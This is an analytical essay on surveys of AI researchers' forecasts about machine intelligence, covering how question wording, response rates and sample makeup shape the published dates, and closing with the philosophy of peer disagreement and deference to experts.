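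Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the answers as percentages: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62%. Michie's own article shows the results as a graph without the numbers, so it doesn't explain the missing 38%. But Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives the number of respondents as 63, so the "percentages" are probably numbers of people, with one person missing. If so, 27% of those who answered said 20 years, 31% said 50 and 40% said more than 50.

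Respondents who thought machine intelligence impossible had to choose "more than 50 years" or skip the question. Twenty-five chose that answer and about five seem to have skipped the question, so anywhere from zero to about 30 of the 67 respondents (45%) may have thought it impossible.

The poll does show that Herbert Simon's optimism was unusual in the field. Seven years after he predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years, about 70% of these scientists expected to wait 50 years or more. Grace points out that their median answer, 50 years, was longer than the median in almost every later survey. Even so, 37 of the 62 gave a date of 2022 or earlier, which was too early.

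### The vote at AI@50

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to celebrate the 1956 summer project that launched the field. The organisers gave the audience wireless voting devices and asked them multiple-choice questions. The audience included every living participant of the 1956 project, other prominent AI researchers, a few theoreticians and a group of graduate students with US defence funding. Müller attended, and he and Bostrom later obtained the unpublished results.

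| Achievement | Votes | "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 50 (41%) |
| We understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 19 (21%) |
| We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 110 | 15 (14%) |

On simulating every aspect of intelligence, another 41% chose "more than 50 years", and 19% expected it sooner. The wording echoes the proposal for the 1956 project, which Moor (2006) quotes in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*. The proposal's conjecture was that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Fifty years later, two-fifths of the voters at the anniversary rejected something close to that conjecture, though not necessarily the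 conjecture itself, because a person can think a machine is possible in principle and still expect that nobody will ever build it.

AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought "every aspect of human intelligence" included consciousness. Someone who believes a machine could do every job but never feel anything might then vote "never" despite thinking HLMI is feasible.

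The other two votes fit this suggestion. If everyone who voted on the brain's architecture also voted on simulating every aspect of intelligence, at least 22 people said the simulation would never be achieved but expected researchers to understand the architecture well enough to simulate human thought. They apparently thought either that human intelligence includes something besides thought, or that people would learn how to build the simulation but never finish it.

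### What a tick meant in Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey between late 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and received 170 responses, from four groups:

- 72 from conferences on AGI
- 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI
- 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence

Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They gave the years by which HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's weaker sense, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. For each probability, they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

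| Probability of HLMI | Ticked "never" | What the tick means |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | HLMI has less than a 10% chance of ever existing |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | HLMI is more likely never to exist than to exist |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | There is more than a 10% chance that HLMI will never exist |

None of these ticks means "impossible". Even the two people who ticked "never" for 10% could have given HLMI a 9% chance. Someone who was 89% sure that HLMI would arrive should have ticked "never" for 90%, so it would be wrong to report that 16.5% of experts think HLMI will never exist. Anyone who ticked "never" for 10% should also have ticked it for 50% and 90%. If everyone was consistent, then of the 28 who ticked it for 90%, two put the chance of HLMI below 10%, five put it between 10% and 50%, and 21 thought HLMI more likely than not.

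Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. A mean can't include them because "never" is not a year, but a median can if "never" is ranked later than any year. Including them would change little for the 50% question, where only seven answers are missing. For the 90% question, the published median of 2075 is the middle answer among the roughly 142 people who gave a year. Ranking the other 28 last would move the median to about 60% of the way through the dated answers. So 2075 is probably too early as a summary of all 170, though working out by how much would require the individual answers.

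In the same survey, before asking about dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven people ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, so more than 20 of the 30 either contradicted themselves or meant something milder, perhaps that no single method would be enough. A writer could therefore cite the same 170 people to show that many experts reject machine intelligence, by quoting 17.8%, or that hardly any do, by quoting 1.2%.

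### Why 41% and 4.1% differ

The 4.1% figure is the natural comparison for the 41% from AI@50, because in both cases answering "never" suggests that the respondent thought this outcome more likely than not. The tenfold gap could come from the question format, the respondents or the achievement they were considering.

The format matters because AI@50 voters could give only one answer. Suppose a voter thought there was a 40% chance that machines would never simulate human intelligence, a 35% chance that they would after more than 50 years, and a 25% chance that they would sooner. She may well have chosen "never" because it was the most likely of the three, although she thought machines had a 60% chance of succeeding. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, she would have given a year by which success was 50% likely and ticked "never" only for 90%. The AI@50 question also didn't ask voters to assume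 that science would continue undisturbed, so a voter could choose "never" because she expected a nuclear war.

But the format can't explain the whole gap. Someone who gives "never" a 10% chance or less has at least 90% to divide among the other four answers, so she must give one of them more than 20% and will choose it over "never". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only the 28 people who ticked "never" for 90% thought its chance was higher than 10%. If all 170 respondents had used the AI@50 format and picked the answer they thought likeliest, at most 28 of them (16.5%) could have said "never".

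The difference in who was surveyed probably matters too. The largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from conferences on AGI, which people who think AGI is impossible are unlikely to attend. The group from the conference on philosophy and theory was more sceptical, and Hubert Dreyfus had been one of the main speakers there. Yet only seven people in the entire survey answered "never" when asked by what year machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. Even if all seven had been in the smallest group, the Greek researchers, they would have made up only 27% of it. So differences between the respondents could explain the whole gap only if the AI@50 audience was more doubtful than any of these four groups.

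Müller and Bostrom may also have missed doubters who saw no point in filling in the form, since more than two-thirds of the people they invited did not respond. But to raise the share who ticked "never" for a 50% chance of machine intelligence from 4.1% to 41%, more than half of the non-respondents would have had to tick it too.

The clearest evidence that answers depend on the achievement in question comes from AI@50, where 41% answered "never" when asked about every aspect of human intelligence, but only 14% did when asked about the architecture of the brain. HLMI was also an easier target than every aspect of human intelligence, because a machine had to match a typical human in only most professions and did not have to be conscious.

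The question format can't be the only cause of the gap, and the difference in who was surveyed probably isn't either, but the two together could have produced it. If 18 of the 43 people from the philosophy conference had ticked "never" for 90%, as many as 42% of that group might have voted "never" at AI@50. Opinions may also have shifted in the six years between the surveys. To measure each cause, researchers would have to randomly assign people in one sample to different versions of the question, as AI Impacts later did in ESPAI with questions about dates.

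### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Müller and Bostrom had given too much weight to people outside mainstream research. He polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title reserved for accomplished researchers, and published the results in MIT Technology Review. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 25% never.

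Etzioni added the last two figures and reported that 92.5% of the Fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He took this as evidence that experts did not see it as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni hadn't asked the Fellows about the threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", though he was one of the best-known researchers warning about the risk.

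Dafoe and Russell were right to separate "more than 25 years" from "never". A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen "more than 25 years". Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors would probably have chosen it too, since their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050 and superintelligence would come later still. Twenty Fellows said "never". Some of them may have expected machines to equal people at most jobs without greatly surpassing the best minds in every field. But anyone who thought HLMI would never exist would presumably have said the same of superintelligence, so probably no more than 25% of the Fellows who answered ruled out HLMI.

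### A question about methods

In 2025 the AAAI published a study of the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers under its president, Francesca Rossi, together with a survey of 475 people, according to The Decoder. More than three-quarters of the respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, Fortune (2025) reports. That is a judgment about current approaches, though it is easy to mistake for one about whether AGI is feasible at all.

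This is a judgement about known methods, and it is little evidence that researchers think machine intelligence will never be built. Fortune cites it in support of LeCun, who expects machine intelligence to come by other means. Rossi herself believes that if people achieve AGI, they will do so by combining neural networks with structured reasoning instead of relying on deep learning alone, according to IBM's *Beyond big models*.

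People who replied by early 2025 were judging the approaches of that time. Developers have since changed how they train models and what software they run them with. It is a matter of opinion whether those changes count as scaling or as new approaches, so even later successes may not show whether the majority was right.

### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about feasibility and methods in an online poll between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the fullest account. The poll defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Four of the researchers (3.9%) said such a system cannot be achieved. Another 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two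 years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

Like the AI@50 question, the Cybernews question let people either choose a time or say it would never happen, but the share who said never was about a tenth as large. The format alone therefore doesn't produce a high figure. Cybernews also set an easier target, because its definition covers only intellectual tasks, not the simulation of a human mind. The researchers it surveyed had seen twenty more years of progress.

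On methods, 52.4% (54 people) said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Of the 103 participants, 68 said that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 68 must also have said that it needs a breakthrough. Most of the 19 presumably expected the breakthrough soon.

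Other answers are harder to reconcile. Twenty-three people said that AGI exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to build it, so at least three people said the first without saying the second. Only four people called AGI unachievable, so a few careless answers could double that share or reduce it to almost nothing.

Chance also matters in a sample this small. Even if Cybernews had picked the 103 at random from all AI researchers, the true share who think AGI unachievable could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and there is no sign that it did pick them at random. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports how many people Cybernews invited or how it found them, so readers can't tell from these accounts whether enthusiasts were more likely to take part. By comparison, the latest ESPAI invited nearly 20,000 authors from six leading publication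 venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), though its response rate was only about 10%.

Cybernews also accepted anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which may not have been peer-reviewed. That makes its sample broader than Etzioni's but not necessarily better informed. A larger poll of the same kind would still reach few philosophers, neuroscientists or mathematicians, although some arguments for "never" depend on knowledge from those fields.

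## How far apart are researchers' dates, and why do they depend on the question?

Few AI researchers who answer surveys say "never", so most of their disagreement is about dates. The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the fourth Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts gathered the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied. Their combined answers give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098, Portfolio reports.

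The dates for HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation, are 56 years apart, even though the two sound like almost the same achievement. The gap was even larger in earlier editions.

| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
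| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts first published 2059 as the HLMI date for 2022, but its paper on the next edition gives 2060.)

Between 2016 and 2024 the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, but eight years of that 27-year drop came from the passage of time. Someone who never changes her mind keeps the same date while her wait gets shorter, so the date is a better measure of changing opinion. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the wait had become eight years shorter since 2016, but the date had moved only two years earlier. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval, but AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

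The FAOL date has been less steady. It moved almost thirty years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. The HLMI date moved slightly earlier between 2016 and 2022, and it is hard to think of news from that period that would have made researchers more optimistic about tasks but much more pessimistic about occupations. Dates more than a century away probably depend heavily on a few people's answers and on how the surveyors combine the answers.

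### From three answers to one date

The year 2047 in the 2023 results was calculated by averaging researchers' forecasts, and is not a typical researcher's own answer. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. It then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and found the year when the average reached 50%.

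The average of researchers' answers can differ from the median. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 45% and 100%, the average is 50%, but the median is 45%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much such choices matter. He found that the wording of the questions mattered much more than the type of curve, which made only a small difference.

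### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI randomly assigns respondents one of two versions of its question about HLMI. Some estimate the years by which HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, while others estimate the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

In the raw data from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median answer of 20. Respondents who were instead asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The survey could therefore be reported as giving a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2043 or by about 2063, depending on which question is used.

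The use of medians can't explain this difference. Half of the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years or less. Anyone who gives it a 50% chance within 15 years must, to be consistent, give it at least 50% within 20. So if the second group held the same opinions, at least half of its members should have answered 50% or more, and its median should have been at least 50%. With hundreds of people randomly assigned to it, the second group is unlikely to have simply been more doubtful.

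Each respondent answered only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the result suggests that many respondents had no settled probability beforehand and worked one out on the spot, influenced by the numbers in the question. Asking for the year when HLMI reaches a 50% chance assumes that there is such a year. A researcher who sees "20 years" may start by considering whether that sounds soon. These explanations are guesses, since the survey measured the size of the effect but not its cause.

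AI Impacts combines both versions in its forecast of 2047, which is 24 years after the survey and lies between the two medians. Combining them is a fair way to avoid favouring one wording, but it doesn't make 2047 the researchers' true opinion, because a third wording might have moved the date again.

Wording doesn't affect every answer this strongly. Critics of ESPAI have objected to its questions about human extinction, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that everyone who finished the survey was asked about such outcomes in two different ways. The 2023 median was 5% for three of the four variations and 10% for the other. This agreement is reassuring, though people tend to choose round numbers like 5% and 10% for any small risk, and dates give them more room to differ.

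### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the dates for HLMI and FAOL is larger than the effect of asking for a year rather than a probability, and harder to explain. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. HLMI also covers tasks that nobody does for a living, so if anything, one might expect it to come later than FAOL. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stresses that HLMI sets a high bar because its definition covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones.

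*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different participants answered about HLMI and about FAOL, as with the two versions of the HLMI question. So no individual predicted that machines would do every task in 2042 and every job in 2098. The inconsistency appears only when the group's answers are combined, and we don't know whether any participant would repeat it if they saw both questions together.

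Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several ways the questions differ.

The HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question doesn't. A researcher who expects a war or a ban might therefore give a later date for FAOL even if she agrees with other researchers about the technology. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of a disruption that stops progress for good. Her probability for FAOL will reach 50% only at the date when it would be 71% if she assumed no disruption (0.5 ÷ 0.7). Since many researchers' probabilities rise slowly, going from 50% to 71% could take decades. But few respondents are likely to have worked this out, and the HLMI instruction would need a very large effect to produce a gap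 of 56 years.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before they reach full automation, people in the FAOL group consider particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that they think will be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about how a machine would replace a midwife or a judge will find it harder to imagine that every job could be automatable by 2042. People in the HLMI group answer without first considering particular jobs. If this explanation is right, the later date comes from people who thought about difficult cases, and it may be the better considered of the two. But those cases could also have influenced them too much, because a person who has just picked the hardest job she can think of may overestimate how hard it is to automate.

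Finally, the two groups may have understood the milestones differently. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Respondents may also have taken FAOL to require that employers replace people, although they were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this mistake when it says that FAOL requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists writing about the definition can misread it, some researchers filling in a questionnaire probably did too.

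A mixture of these explanations seems more likely than plain incoherence, but none of them justifies ignoring the FAOL answers, as people who report the survey often do. AI Impacts itself admitted in 2022 that its summary left out the FAOL data "biasedly", and Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has received far more publicity. He recommends combining the two into one estimate so that nobody can pick the date they prefer, but this would mix the answers of people who may have had different events in mind.

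The choice of question therefore changes the date more than eight years of news about AI did. The HLMI date moved 19 years between 2016 and 2024, while the HLMI and FAOL dates in the 2024 results are almost three times as far apart.

### Unsure experts and divided experts

A single date also doesn't show how sure each expert is or how much the experts disagree. The table shows three imaginary panels of four experts, each of whom states the chance that machine intelligence will arrive by 2047.

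| Panel | The four experts' answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% |
| Divided | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 50% |
| Both | 1%, 39%, 60%, 100% | 50% |

All three panels would produce the headline "experts expect machine intelligence by 2047". A non-expert who consults the unsure panel doesn't have to choose between its members, because they all tell her it could go either way. On the divided panel, everyone is certain and two of the four are wrong, so she again faces Goldman's novice/two-experts problem.

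The real answers resemble the third panel. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 years and a 90% chance within 200 years. The 10% and 90% dates are 150 years apart, so a reader learns little from the 50% date about when to expect the event, even if the forecast is reasonable.

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, which combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations, shows both how unsure the typical expert is and how much experts disagree. The median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts put the chance of automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

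If automation arrives by 2048, an expert who gave it a 60% chance will have assigned that outcome sixty times the probability that an expert who gave it 1% did. If it doesn't arrive by then, the second expert's forecast will have been better, but only by a factor of about 2.5, because the second gave that outcome 99% and the first gave it 40%. The civil servant from earlier, whose plan was worth paying for if the chance of machine intelligence was above 2%, would fund it on the first expert's forecast and reject it on the second's, assuming her plan is for the same event and date.

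Part of that range comes from differences in what people were asked. Adamczewski combined answers about HLMI with answers about FAOL, and answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, so some of the experts at 1% and at 60% might have agreed if they had seen the same question. But individual answers vary widely even within one question. In its summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts plotted individual forecasts as thin lines and remarked that people "disagreed a lot".

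Adamczewski therefore suggests that graphs of the results should show a shaded band for the middle half of experts, instead of a few individual lines that AI Impacts picks at random. The band shows how much the experts disagree, and the slope of the central line shows how unsure the median expert is. A newspaper that prints only the year when the central line reaches 50% leaves out both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

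### What LEAP asks about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it can track how their opinions change. Its panel includes economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. On some narrow questions, their forecasts are fairly close. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

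The public's date is the latest of the three. In Walsh's 2017 survey, however, the public gave earlier dates than the experts, perhaps because the public respondents had come from an article about AI. LEAP's public expected less progress than its experts in 71% of forecasts, according to Portfolio, while the median expert expected much less than the leaders of the main AI companies. People closer to the technology tend to expect more from it, but those closest to it also have the most to gain if others share their expectations.

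LEAP's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. To count as AGI here, an AI system must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

It would be a mistake to shorten this to "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050". The year 2050 applies only if the panel comes to agree that AGI exists before 2100. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. She would reach 50% some years later, when five-eighths of the cases in which it happens at all had already occurred. (The two medians may also belong to different people, so even 40% is only a rough guide to what a typical panelist thinks.)

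The dates look very different in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, in which about two-thirds of the researchers expected AGI within five years or thought it already existed. But Cybernews set a lower standard for AGI, the level of a well-trained person. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents said AGI already existed, but only 5.9% said the same of superintelligence, a higher standard. The two polls also reached different people at different times, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

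### Forecasting the panel's verdict

LEAP asks what most panelists will agree on because people may never agree on whether AGI exists. A forecasting question needs someone to decide how it turned out, and Musk and LeCun would make poor joint referees. A vote of the panel provides an answer that the institute can record. But a forecast of a vote is not a forecast of the thing people are voting on. The relationship is:

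P(panel agrees) = P(agrees | AGI exists) × P(AGI exists) + P(agrees | it doesn't) × P(it doesn't)

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will exist by 2050. If it does, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the panel will recognise it, because some members will demand a harder test. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the panel will mistake an impressive product for AGI. She should then estimate the chance that the panel votes yes as 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 46%. Landgrebe and Smith could say that AGI will never exist and, without contradicting themselves, still put the chance of a yes vote at 30% if they thought their colleagues were easy to impress.

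The institute's first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew criticism over this difference. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A commenter objected that the report didn't support that summary.

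The commenter was right. The question had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute corrected its description, explaining that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

The two numbers are easy to confuse because they can be equal. An expert who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that everyone will recognise it if it comes, would expect it to get 23% of the votes on average. Another expert may be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to exaggerate it, and so give the same answer. The average doesn't show how many experts of each kind answered, so the first version of the summary reported something that the survey had not measured.

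Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also criticised the same question for making respondents choose between the three scenarios. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no answer that fitted. Their votes would count as "slow", so readers could not tell how many people thought that scenario too ambitious. Here too the options could affect the answers, because a list in which the most modest choice is still a considerable advance may make a moderate advance seem like the sensible middle.

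### Who answers, and who doesn't

All these results depend on who takes part. For its 2024 edition, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. The year before, it had reached 18,459 working addresses, and 15% of the people had responded.

A low response rate can bias a survey when people's opinions affect whether they reply. Researchers who think a great deal about machine intelligence may be glad to answer a questionnaire about it, while those who consider the subject silly may delete the invitation.

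A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 edition, thought this problem serious enough to question whether the survey was worth its cost. The commenter estimated that AI Impacts had spent $138,000 on payments to participants alone, and suggested offering $100 each to about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers instead. The same budget would have paid for 1,380 answers, a response rate of about 35%. If the higher payment had worked, the sample would have been smaller but probably more trustworthy. Someone replied that AI Impacts had tried $100 the previous year and that, if anything, fewer people had responded. The commenter found this hard to believe, but researchers on industry salaries may well not care about the difference in payment.

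Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in the same discussion how large the bias was likely to be, which is a useful question because any survey might be biased. Suppose half of the people who answered expect HLMI by 2042, and researchers with that opinion were three times as likely to respond as the others. Then only a quarter of the researchers AI Impacts invited would expect HLMI by 2042. If 10% responded overall, 20% of the people with early dates replied and about 7% of those with later ones. Another participant in the discussion argued that a threefold effect was implausible. It does seem large for a short email about the future of AI, but a smaller effect could still move the date by several years.

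AI Impacts did look for signs of bias. Grace and colleagues compared the people who responded in 2023 with those who didn't and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. They had also limited what people could learn about the questions before deciding to take part, which makes it harder for opinions about HLMI to affect who responds. The comparison of groups is weaker evidence, because a researcher's country or seniority doesn't reveal what she thinks about HLMI. Even if professors and students responded in the right proportions, the respondents in both groups could still be mainly enthusiasts.

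In her *FAQ*, Grace also defends the response rate by comparing it with the 4% that another survey of AI researchers achieved. The comparison shows that busy researchers are hard to reach and that AI Impacts does relatively well, but not that 10% or 15% is enough.

The makeup of the sample can change the forecast even among people with similar credentials. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. A sample with more researchers who had studied in Asia would therefore have produced an earlier date without being any more or less distinguished. Trusting only the most cited researchers would not have settled the matter, because they were as divided as everyone else.

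AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds people to invite. These researchers see new models before anyone else, and they probably expect HLMI sooner. But adding them would not change the headline result much. If one company researcher were added for every ten people who answered, and all of those added were certain of HLMI by 2042, the average chance for that year would rise from 50% to 54.5%. Anyone who thinks the shortage is a serious defect must therefore believe that company researchers' opinions deserve more weight than other researchers' opinions.

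The age of the answers may be a bigger problem. Respondents gave them in December 2024, and companies have released new models in the 21 months since. The HLMI date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only 14 months apart. The researchers who said 2042 might give an earlier date today, or a later one if the newer models have disappointed them.

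## Should one average the experts or judge the arguments?

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts averaged researchers' probabilities to get a date of 2047 for HLMI, without assessing which researchers had the better arguments. Philosophers disagree about whether to handle expert disputes this way. They often begin with a simpler case, a dispute over a restaurant bill.

### Disagreement between equals

The philosopher Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines splitting a bill equally with friends after adding a 20% tip. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, while a friend who is just as good at mental arithmetic gets $45. Although both feel confident, Christensen thinks he should now consider the two answers about equally likely until someone checks them with a calculator. He welcomes such disagreement because it gives people a chance to notice their own mistakes.

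Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal-weight view, that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. He argues that denying this leads to absurdity. Suppose Christensen and a friend have disagreed about the arithmetic on 20 bills, one of them was right each time, and they never checked which. If Christensen always thinks it 70% likely that he was right, he must conclude that he was right about 14 times and his friend about six. He would then have evidence that he is better at arithmetic than she is, merely from disagreeing with her.

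Giving two answers equal weight doesn't mean settling on the number between them. In Christensen's restaurant example, he calculates that each person owes $43 and his friend calculates $45, but he has no reason to think that each person owes $44. Similarly, if one researcher is confident that machine intelligence will arrive around 2035 and another is confident that it will arrive around 2095, a listener who trusts them equally should take both dates seriously rather than expect it in 2065.

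The philosopher Thomas Kelly replies in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the original evidence still counts. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of machine intelligence by 2050. One researcher judges it correctly and says 20%, while an equally able colleague misjudges it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both move to 50%. Kelly thinks the researcher who reasoned well should move less than her colleague, because the original evidence still supports 20%, though their disagreement is evidence too.

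Kelly is probably right about what the evidence supports. But both researchers believe that they reasoned well, so his view doesn't help them find out which of them should change their opinion less. They could tell only if one of them had made a glaring mistake. For example, if Christensen's friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen could have ignored her.

### What changes for a novice

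A novice has no answer of her own to defend. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) gives the example of Oliver, who knows nothing about trees. Two peers, Adam and Beatrice, have argued at length about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80% sure that it is, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver has no reason to favour either of them, so Lewis thinks he should say 60%.

The Brier rule shows why this is sensible. If the tree is an oak, Adam's penalty is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, but Oliver's is 0.16. If it isn't an oak, their penalties average 0.40 and his is 0.36. Either way, Oliver does better by averaging their estimates than he would on average by picking one at random.

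Kelly's reply doesn't help Oliver, because even if Beatrice has read the leaves correctly, he can't tell that she has. He could treat a single adviser as what Elga calls a guru, believing whatever he would expect her to believe if she also had his evidence, but he can't do this with two advisers who contradict each other.

Experts can have grounds for discounting their opponents' views that novices lack. Critics of the equal-weight view say it would force people to suspend judgement about almost everything interesting, since they have clever friends who disagree with them. Elga answers that people who disagree about a large question usually disagree about many related ones too, so they may not regard each other as peers. LeCun thinks Landgrebe and Smith are wrong about what machines can learn, so he has grounds for trusting them less about machine intelligence. A novice has no opinions on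 these related questions, so she has a stronger reason than LeCun to give both sides equal weight, provided she has some reason to think they are equally reliable.

### The case for deferring

Lewis extends Oliver's policy to nearly everyone. He argues that people should base their probabilities almost entirely on what their peers and superiors think, and give their own conviction no more weight than a single peer's. He advises people to find the group most likely to know the answer, believe its members if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

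Lewis supports this with an analogy to measurement. With a poor thermometer, the average of ten independent readings has about a third of the error of a single reading. Human judgement is also a poor instrument, so averaging many people's judgements should cancel some of their errors, though not an error they all share. An expert's judgement is better still. Lewis compares the expert to an atomic clock and the amateur to a sundial, and someone who can read the atomic clock should not adjust the time towards the sundial.

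He denies that this discards the arguments. Adam's 80% already reflects his reasons for thinking the tree is an oak. If Adam averages his figure with Beatrice's and then moves back towards his own because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice.

People often justify ignoring experts by pointing to their biases or past mistakes. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Showing that economists forecast badly doesn't help an amateur who forecasts no better and knows less economics. He grants that some mavericks turn out to be right, but in his experience even the good ones are wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance.

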